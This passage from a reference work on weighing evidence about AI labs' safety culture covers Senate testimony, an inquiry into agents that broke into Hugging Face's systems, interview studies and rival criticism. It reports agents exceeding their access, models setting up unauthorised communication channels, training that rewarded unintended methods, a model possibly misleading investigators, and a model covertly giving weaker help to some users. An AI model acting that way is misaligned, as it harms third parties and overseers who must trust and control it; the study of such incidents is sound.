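| Sutskever accused Altman of lying before the dismissal | The memo, which Sutskever confirmed under oath | Documented |
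| Kwon did not recognise the advice that Altman had reportedly cited | Kwon's Slack message | Documented |
| Altman had a say in who would oversee the review | His text to Nadella | Documented |
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Murati's testimony | One side's word |
| Altman told the board that unapproved GPT-4 features had approval | Toner's account, which approval records could confirm | One side's word |
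| Altman meant to deceive the board | Former colleagues' inference, which he denies | One side's word |
| Effective altruists staged a coup | Altman's advisers | One side's word |
| Toner was the keenest director on a merger with Anthropic | Sutskever's recollection | One side's word |

### William Saunders's testimony on security

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at the company bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

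Lying to Congress can be a crime, and Saunders was describing access he said he had himself. His claim is also specific enough for OpenAI to check against its old permission settings. But no OpenAI lawyer cross-examined him, and the senators had a few minutes each for questions and no internal records to compare with his account. He was also already a known critic, having signed the "Right to Warn" letter three months earlier.

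Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board had also warned about weak security, though mainly against foreign spies. He and Saunders had worked on the same team, so their accounts are only partly independent. If Saunders was right, OpenAI gave engineers more access than they needed, as many fast-growing software companies do. His testimony is more damaging to OpenAI than it would be to an ordinary company because OpenAI itself had warned that AI could become extremely dangerous.

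### The METR and Redwood inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. It discloses far more about the terms of their work than OpenAI disclosed about the terms of WilmerHale's.

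| | WilmerHale | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The dismissal, for a committee of OpenAI's board | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, over dates that OpenAI chose |
| Records | More than 30,000 documents | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews | Dozens | Nine OpenAI researchers in some depth |
| Payment | A law firm hired by the board committee | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
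| Published result | About 800 words from OpenAI | 91 pages from the researchers, after redactions by OpenAI |

The researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's office, but two further visits brought the total to six days. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and they expanded and revised their findings. If they had published after the second visit, their conclusions would have been based on a sample that the company had selected.

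Even six days was far too short to read all the transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to analyse them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the intrusion. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the other model, which OpenAI had shut down.

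OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from omissions marked in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR also needs good relations with AI companies, and harsh treatment of a company that volunteers information could discourage others from doing so. The researchers acknowledged that this had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings. METR's dependence on cooperation is also part of the background to OpenAI's later firing of staff who had dealt with METR.

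The report contains little about OpenAI's own conduct. The researchers praised its staff as forthcoming, and several employees told them that its models had been setting up unauthorised ways to communicate since at least May. But the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR had earlier proposed that independent investigators also ask whether such an incident was part of a pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The answers would have revealed more about the company, but these questions were also out of scope.

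The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct came from its own 37-page account, published the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that during training the company had sometimes rewarded models that got results by unintended methods, which may have encouraged the behaviour. These admissions are credible because they hurt OpenAI, but they don't show that it admitted everything. METR and Redwood did not see the account before publication or check its claims.

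OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. These advisers were also working for OpenAI. State officials have stronger powers than outside reviewers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the reports came out, and could ask for information the METR agreement left out, such as who saw the warning signs and what they did about them.

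## Academic interviews and fieldwork with people who build AI

Academic researchers can't compel anyone to testify, and AI companies rarely open their records to them, so most rely on volunteers who talk for up to an hour on the condition that nobody will be able to identify them. This lets researchers reach people whom courts and reporters have little reason to question, including staff who have never fallen out with a manager. But very few of the people in these studies are known to have worked at a frontier developer.

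### How interview studies work

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied what happens to people whom technology companies employ to make their AI products more ethical. They listed 85 professionals with varied jobs and backgrounds, then asked those they reached to suggest others (snowball sampling). They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25.

Snowball sampling helps researchers reach people who would ignore a stranger, but participants often recommend colleagues who think as they do. To counter this, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked participants in their study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, to recommend people who might disagree with them. They also recruited through published papers and conference workshops. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 agreed to take part.

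Before an interview, the researcher explains the study and asks for consent. Field told participants they could skip any question and could withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours. Universities usually require an ethics board to review such procedures, as one did for Ali and colleagues. Field and colleagues published their consent script but did not mention a review.

Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher asks everyone the same main questions but can follow up on interesting answers. Field and colleagues published their 14 core questions. One was whether participants' colleagues talked regularly about automating AI research, and whether they were worried or excited. None was about managers overruling a safety objection, so the absence of such stories from the paper is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

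Researchers then *code* the transcripts, labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into themes. For example, Field found 12 transcripts with the idea that labs would keep powerful models to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage. Ideally, two people code the same transcripts separately and compare results. Field developed the codes alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. For the paper's charts, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify each participant's position. The participants included Anthropic staff, though there is no obvious reason that would distort most of the classifications.

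A published method also lets readers notice inconsistencies. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced AI for internal use. In the results section, 20 people are reported as giving a clear answer to a similar question, and only half of them expected labs to keep such models internal. The two counts may measure slightly different things, but a reader who saw only the abstract would think the participants agreed more than they did.

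Ethnography relies on long observation, usually on site, instead of people's descriptions of their own work. The researcher takes notes in the room, which avoids some memory errors like those John Dean made about his meetings with Nixon. But ethnography is slow and needs the company's permission. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions as they go.

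### What academics offer and what they give up

Academics can learn as much from people who have seen nothing unusual as from those with the newsworthy stories that reporters look for. Ali and colleagues interviewed four people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics, to find out how colleagues viewed ethics staff.

Academics also often disclose what might bias them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview and survey study of AI safety and ethics researchers, notes in its position statement that three of its authors also work on technical AI safety. Journalists do this less often, although the New Yorker reporters who wrote about Altman disclosed their interests.

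In return, academics usually give up naming companies and checking individual claims. A reporter who hears that a manager ignored a warning can ask the manager for a response. An academic who did this might expose the participant, so interview studies mostly report what people said happened without verifying it.

Academic work is also slow. Field and colleagues did their interviews in August and September 2025 and published them in March 2026. In these interviews, one lab researcher was looking forward to a coding assistant that would make them three to five times faster. By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. The interviews may be a poor guide to how lab staff talk now that much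 of what they anticipated has happened.

Some journalists work like ethnographers. In an interview with Qureshi, Jasmine Sun described her reporting on Silicon Valley as an "anthropology of disruption". She goes to the AI world's parties and conferences and interviews people off the record. She recalled someone who thought that superintelligent AIs deserved to survive more than humans did, an opinion that few employees would share with a university researcher who was recording them. Sun didn't think the view was common in the labs, but readers have only her impression as evidence.

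### Ethics staff at technology companies

Early studies mostly looked at "responsible AI", which covers problems such as discrimination, privacy and unexplained decisions. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners at major companies that developed or used AI, and mapped which organisational structures helped or hindered their work. The interviewees were a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed.

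Ali and colleagues asked why companies with published ethics principles so often failed to act on them. Sociologists call this gap *decoupling*. A school might adopt a new teaching policy, for example, while its teachers carry on as before. The ethics staff in the study said most colleagues were friendly and willing to help, but that they themselves had little authority and had to rely on persuasion. They described three main obstacles:

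- *Launch dates.* Product managers controlled time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only when a model was nearly finished.
- *Metrics.* Companies rewarded growth in revenue or users. One intern had to find proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong.
- *Reorganisations.* The same intern had three bosses in three months, and nobody could tell him what the team had already tried.

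Some participants described better practices at a few companies, where teams had to assess a product's impact at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

The most useful witness may have been Siva, a director who did not work on ethics. He said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". He meant this as praise, but it supports the ethics staff's complaint that managers could ignore them. Ali and colleagues add that academics had repeatedly criticised Siva's part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers have no reason to exaggerate how little influence ethics staff have.

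Complaints may also be taken more seriously if they look technical. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists, and found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of numbers and automation. Several of Ali's participants similarly described trying to invent a metric for fairness because their companies rewarded little that wasn't measured. If technical complaints do carry more weight, a company might take an ethical concern seriously when a test produces a score, yet dismiss an employee who simply thinks a product is a bad idea.

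Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed reported companies giving responsible AI less priority than other AI development. They also found progress, with studies since 2023 more often describing dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. The best evidence of change comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, because a different choice of participants can't explain the difference. The practitioners thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. But recent studies still describe teams with too few people and too little time.

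These 120 papers should count as fewer than 120 independent sources. Most of the studies included Americans, probably from many of the same large companies, and researchers who recruit by referral may interview the same people. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, so the papers are little help in understanding DeepSeek or Alibaba. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had written studies of the kind they were reviewing. Working at Microsoft gives those five a reason to stress progress, which makes the review's finding of persistent neglect more credible.

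### Eleven researchers from frontier labs

Field and colleagues came closest to the companies this reference covers. Seven of their 25 participants worked at a frontier developer, by which they meant OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four more had previously worked at one. They cite two earlier interview studies of automated AI research, which had only eight and five participants in total.

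Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed the subject at work. One said that leaders "talk openly" about the dangers and encourage staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who doubted that AI would reach human level had these conversations, which were encouraged "by the top". Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

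One explanation for this divide is that lab staff have watched models overcome limits that sceptics thought permanent. Another, which some participants pointed out, is that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs. The study's recruitment may also have widened the divide. Ten participants came through referrals or contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People in that network are probably more worried about AI than the average lab employee.

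The small sample also limits what the study can rule out. If managers had discouraged one lab researcher in ten from talking about risk, a random sample of seven would include none of those researchers 48% of the time, and this study did not recruit at random. Interviews like these can show that an opinion exists in the labs and why people hold it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

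### Observing OpenAI and the AI safety community

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusual case of long observation, carried out in partnership with OpenAI. From January to April 2024, the researchers followed 19 online workshops in which mental health experts drafted rules for how a model should answer people in distress. They recorded the sessions, asked questions during them and interviewed the experts at the end. The researchers noticed that the experts wanted to test a draft rule on a model immediately, and built them a tool for doing so.

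The study names the company, which is rare. But the nine people it observed were outside clinicians recruited and paid by OpenAI and its partners, and OpenAI or its collaborators set each agenda. The study shows that OpenAI spent months consulting experts on a sensitive subject, but not what OpenAI's own staff said about the rules after the experts logged off.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider community that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have produced a community with its own values and ways of deciding what is true, and that its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*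 (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and draws attention to the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and to the danger that its members will come to think alike.

This research reveals little about how any lab makes decisions, but it helps in judging whether insider accounts are independent of one another. If employees of two labs describe the same danger in the same words, they may have learned those words on a forum years before either was hired. Ben Goertzel made a similar point about Jacob Coxon's fears. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, said that the group was also studying how alignment researchers work, which could reveal more about life inside the labs.

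| Study | Who took part | Known to work at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics staff | Unknown, because the companies are anonymous |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers | 7 current and 4 former employees |
| Feng and colleagues | 9 mental health experts in OpenAI workshops | None |
| Ahmed and colleagues | An online and professional community | Not a study of company staff |

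Ali and colleagues' participants came from companies with at least about 6,000 employees. That excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller then, but not Google or Meta. Studies of "AI developers" may not include anyone who trains large models. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 and surveyed 86 people who build software with models trained by others. They found that these developers were well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them when choosing a model. The study doesn't show whether the same is true inside the labs.

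### Why access is rare, and what anonymity costs

Many of the people Ali and colleagues contacted refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants would not let the researchers record them, so the paper relies on notes of what they said. Companies often require staff to clear interviews with the press office, which has little to gain from a study it can't influence. Employees who take part without permission risk their jobs for a paper that may appear a year later.

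Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members, so a quotation from "a former member who worked on evaluations" might point to two or three people. To protect them, a researcher has to remove the company, the project and the date, which a reader would need to check the story. Researchers can also reveal identifying details by mistake. Field and colleagues replaced participants' affiliations with general descriptions, but an appendix names one PhD student's university, and a similar mistake could do real harm to a lab employee.

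Removing names limits how readers can use a whole study, as well as its individual stories. Readers can't check whether the criticism of Siva's company was fair. They can't tell whether the lab researcher who praised leaders' openness works at Anthropic, which has a reputation for such openness, or at Meta, where it would be more surprising. They also can't tell whether an anonymous participant has already spoken to a journalist. If one of the four former lab researchers was also a source for The New Yorker, the two accounts come from the same person.

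### Do the academic and public accounts support each other?

The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study and OpenAI's public critics both describe people who were supposed to make AI safer but lacked the power to do so. The two groups probably gave these accounts independently. The study was published in 2023, before Jan Leike resigned and before the "Right to Warn" letter. Its participants came from much larger companies than OpenAI and were mostly concerned with fairness, not with AI escaping human control.

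Safety staff at different companies may share a bias that comes from their job. People who are paid to find problems will often think their company fixes too few of them, even if the company is careful. If safety staff almost everywhere complain of having too little authority, the complaint does little to show which companies are careless.

Three findings suggest that the ethics staff's complaint about lacking authority was more than habit. Some of them praised their company's procedures, so not all of them complain regardless of circumstances. The practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 noticed an improvement, which habitual complainers would be less likely to report. Siva and the product managers, who had different jobs and no such grievance, gave answers consistent with the ethics staff's account. These findings make it fairly likely that ethics staff at large technology companies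 did lack authority.

This lends only modest support to the public accounts from OpenAI and cannot replace evidence from the company itself. If the problem is common in the industry, OpenAI is more likely to have had it too, but that is no reason to think OpenAI was worse than other companies. Ethics teams also differ from frontier safety teams. OpenAI had a deployment safety board with a formal role in approving releases, an arrangement few of Ali's participants would have recognised.

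Academic work also includes stories that were already public. Many of Ali's participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as proof of the risks they faced. Their fear was real, but those who had not worked with Gebru knew the story second-hand. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) repeats Leike's statement that safety at OpenAI had fallen behind its products, but it cites a newspaper article, so it isn't a second source for the statement.

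Lab staff told Field and colleagues that their leaders welcomed discussion of risk, which seems to contradict the critics. The interviews took place a year before Coxon resigned, so they give some independent support to his claim that people in the labs privately take the danger seriously. They can't be used to check his claim that Anthropic's staff understand the danger better than OpenAI's, because readers don't know which lab each interviewee works for. Current employees also have reasons to speak well of their leaders, even anonymously, if they believe in the company or own shares in it.

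Both accounts can be true, since leaders may talk freely about catastrophe and still refuse to delay a launch for the team that works on preventing it. Similarly, Ali's participants described colleagues who agreed that ethics mattered but then said there was no time for it before the release.

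## Researchers who criticise rival companies

People who work at one AI lab are often the best-qualified outsiders to judge another. They know how long a thorough safety test takes and what developers usually include in a *system card* or *model card*, the published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. They can also try the other lab's models and hear gossip from friends who work there. But they rarely see how its managers treat someone who objects to a launch.

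AI companies compete for the same customers, recruits and investors, which gives their researchers a reason to think badly of rivals. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes hundreds of conversations he then had with employees of other labs, safety advocates and journalists, which changed his views more than he expected. Anthropic justifies building advanced AI partly by its distrust of anyone else who might lead. He worried that this gave the company an incentive to take a pessimistic view of its rivals' intentions, especially OpenAI's. If he is right, an Anthropic employee's low opinion of OpenAI may result as much from Anthropic's strategy as from anything OpenAI has done. The employees of other labs he spoke to also had reason to present their companies favourably.

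Critics also risk retaliation, because staff at the other company can look for the same fault in the critic's employer and will often find it. A researcher may one day want a job at the other company. Lab employees therefore probably criticise rivals less in public than in private, and their silence about a company is weak evidence that they approve of it.

### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Days earlier, its chatbot had been posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*. He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor.

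According to Futurism, Barak pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek usually published such reports. He also objected to Grok's new "companion mode", which he thought would worsen people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 "without any documentation" of safety testing. According to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*, Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but he thought they still did better than xAI.

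Anyone could check that the report was missing, and Willison (2025), an independent programmer, also noticed this at the time. Outsiders could not check whether xAI had tested the model. The company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). According to TechCrunch, Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Marks's complaint about missing documentation was accurate whether or not Hendrycks was right, but the evidence would not have supported a claim that xAI had done no testing.

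xAI blamed its chatbot's antisemitic posts on faulty instructions. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, replied that a small change in instructions can't push other companies' models that far, which suggested that xAI took a looser approach to safety. Microsoft later ran its own tests and warned customers on its *Grok 4* product page that the model was less aligned than others it offered. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, but it also sold access to Grok 4, so the warning could cost it sales.

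The missing report is only moderate evidence of a careless culture, because companies with better reputations sometimes publish theirs late or not at all. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was months late. If, to use invented figures, 90% of careless companies and 30% of careful ones released at least one important model a year without a timely report, the likelihood ratio would be 3. The missing report would then raise a 20% probability of carelessness to 43%.

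xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The criticism may have prompted it, but xAI was also overdue with a revised safety framework, which it published at about the same time. An online critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the framework's limits were nearly meaningless. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in just under half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It also set a limit on how often a model could answer forbidden requests, fewer than 1 in 20, but did not state whether Grok 4 had met it.

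xAI has continued to publish these reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The documents that Barak and Marks asked for now exist, but they reveal little about how xAI's staff work. Former employees have given a much harsher account. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, The Decoder reports. Taken literally, "zero safety" is an exaggeration, since the model cards describe tests and filters. But this source had worked at xAI and could describe Musk's attitude, which Barak and Marks could only infer from outside.

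### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the results at the same time. The tests used simulated situations, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. They examined whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

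Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but both found problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than comparable Claude models, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. But *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic's admission is quite credible because it had designed these tests and had probably used similar ones while developing Claude, which should have favoured its own model.

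Agreed rules made this criticism more useful than an angry post, because each company had access to the other's models and had to describe its tests. The rules may also have made the criticism gentler, since each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models and that an unfair report could end the cooperation. Companies that expect bad results can decline to take part, so such exercises may never include the labs that most need them.

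The results are only indirect evidence about culture. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, yet o3 was the most robust of its models and o4-mini was among those that caused concern, so a difference in OpenAI's culture can't explain the gap. The ranking also depends on the test. VentureBeat reports that both models resisted jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), even though o4-mini did poorly on the test of cooperation with misuse.

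A model can misbehave in a way that even a careful company didn't expect, or behave well because a careless company got lucky. Knowing what happened after the results arrived would be more informative, such as whether OpenAI's managers delayed a later model to fix the problems Anthropic had found.

### Rivals' criticism of Anthropic

Fortune noted in September 2026 that most public rebukes from departing AI lab staff had been about OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely escaped them for years. Anthropic's competitors were more willing to criticise it. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the arrival of ads in AI chatbots. Sam Altman responded with a long post that called Anthropic "dishonest" and "authoritarian", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Viewers could check at least part of the dishonesty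 charge by comparing the commercials with OpenAI's advertising plans. The charge of authoritarianism was a judgment of a competitor's character, much like Amodei's leaked remarks about OpenAI a month later.

A dispute in June was more informative. The 319-page system card released with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and give less effective help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Many of these critics had a commercial interest, because the limit applied to people building competing models, but Anthropic had described the policy in its own system card.

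Within days Anthropic apologised and told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but promised to make it visible to users. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. The episode shows that Anthropic's managers approved a policy of quietly misleading some customers, disclosed it in a document few customers would read closely, and changed it under pressure. It doesn't show whether they wanted to slow dangerous research or hinder competitors.

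xAI seems to have alluded to the dispute in its model card for Grok 4.5. There xAI promises that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence" and does not reserve any uses of the model as "uncompetitive". A year after Marks had criticised xAI for publishing no safety documentation, the company was apparently using that documentation to criticise his employer. Outsiders would find xAI's promise hard to verify, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary poor one.

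### The "MisAnthropic Statement"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

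The centre's announcement gave three grounds, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an important advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its unilateral promises to pause.
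- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Readers can check the first two charges against the share prospectus and the old and new versions of the policy. To check the third, they would need drafts and letters from the lobbying. The statement also calls Anthropic's conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power", but these documents can't settle a claim about motive. The statement's introduction says Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, so the signatories were accusing Anthropic of misrepresenting itself, not saying that OpenAI or xAI was safer.

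The 92 names published at launch included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anyone can add a name on the site and confirm it by email, so the larger number is weak evidence of expert opinion.

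None of the 92 listed a current or former job at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at a protest outside the company's offices the next day, was not one of the 92. Three listed past work at a competitor: Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company; Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher; and Rob Pike, a programming-language designer who used to work at Google. Others have businesses that might benefit if Anthropic lost influence. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Claude.

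The listed affiliations also leave out some ties. Geoffrey Irving, who appears under a newer organisation, used to work on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Hendrycks, who led the campaign, appears only as director of the Center for AI Safety, although he had advised xAI and defended its testing of Grok 4. He reportedly took a symbolic salary of one dollar from xAI, which makes money an unlikely motive, but readers should still know about the connection.

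Hendrycks stressed that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", which makes a shared ideology an unlikely explanation for their agreement. But the signatories were mostly judging the same public documents, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happens inside Anthropic. They may also have had opposite complaints, since the list includes Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI, which wants development to stop.

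Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, went further than the statement. He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Adler had criticised OpenAI over its Astra model in September, so loyalty to his former employer is unlikely to explain his remark. But he was reporting other people's forecasts, and readers can't tell how many people he meant or what they knew.

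Zarkesh's letter, published eight days after the statement, offers some support from inside Anthropic. He argued that employees who believe the company will do more good than its rivals can more easily justify compromising on safety to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by the company's apparent reluctance to make decisions that risked falling behind. Hendrycks had made much the same point about a company that convinces itself its dominance is "the greater good". Zarkesh was drawing on nearly two years at Anthropic, but he wrote that recent events had moved him to speak, so the statement may have influenced how he described his time there.

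Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This addressed none of the three charges. Amodei had given a more specific defence in October. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports his claims that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost the company money, so they are decent evidence that it sometimes puts safety and security ahead of revenue, but delaying a release doesn't answer a charge about what Anthropic is building.

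In early December Amodei also announced measures to slow development of Anthropic's next generation of models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is closer to an answer, but it isn't evidence of how the company behaved before the announcement.

### Three tests for a rival's criticism

A rival's criticism, like a former employee's, deserves more weight if it names an omission that anyone can check, or if the critic admits their own or their employer's failings. Marks admitted some of Anthropic's in 2025, and he and Evan Hubinger were even more frank after Coxon resigned. A rival's criticism also deserves more weight if the critic's employer meets the standard, because a company can then evidently meet it and still compete. But critics may choose the standards their employers do best on.

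| Criticism | Can outsiders check it? | Does the critic's employer meet the standard? | Does the critic concede anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on Grok 4 | Yes, the report was missing | Mostly | Yes, problems with Anthropic's own releases |
| Barak on Grok 4 | Yes, the report was missing | Mostly, but OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | Only that he worked for a competitor |
| Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | Partly, by testing the same models | Not always, since o3 beat Claude Opus 4 on most measures | Yes, it published that result |
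| xAI's apparent jab at Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic had disclosed the policy | xAI says so, but outsiders can't easily check | No |
| Altman on Anthropic's character | Mostly not | Unclear | Nothing about OpenAI's safety record |

The MisAnthropic Statement doesn't fit this table well because most of its signatories don't work for an AI company. Its charge about the dropped promises to pause passes the first test, but its charge about amassing power doesn't.

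A criticism that fails all three tests can still be true. Someone at OpenAI may be right that xAI's managers ignore their safety staff, but to confirm it a reader would need an account from someone who had worked at xAI, or the managers' replies to those staff.

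## How companies answer damaging claims, and which answers held up

A company accused of something usually holds the records that would settle the matter, so its answer could be better evidence than the accusation. But the company also has the most to lose, and its answer is weak evidence if it would have said the same thing whether or not the accusation was true.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of companies facing a false charge would specifically deny it, and that 20% of those facing a true charge would too, because they were lying or hadn't checked. A specific denial would then multiply the odds that the charge is false by 4, so a reader who had put the chance at 50% should raise it to 80%. Nearly every company will say that it takes safety seriously, whether or not the charge is true, so that answer shouldn't change the reader's estimate.

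### The forms an answer takes

The most informative denials specify what did not happen. In June 2024 Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that certain tests in India had not used any OpenAI models, a claim that a single log could disprove (Roose, 2024). Denying a motive is safer for a company because the denial is harder to disprove. OpenAI did this in October 2026, when it rejected the charge that it had fired three researchers for their warnings about AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026).

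Some denials answer a slightly different charge from the one made. When Vox revealed that OpenAI could cancel the equity of people who refused to sign its exit agreement, Sam Altman replied that the company had never done so, but the charge was about the threat of cancellation.

People also answer claims by saying they don't remember. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", and promised evidence that he never sent. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way". Anyone might forget their wording from nine years earlier, so this answer neither supports nor weakens the claim.

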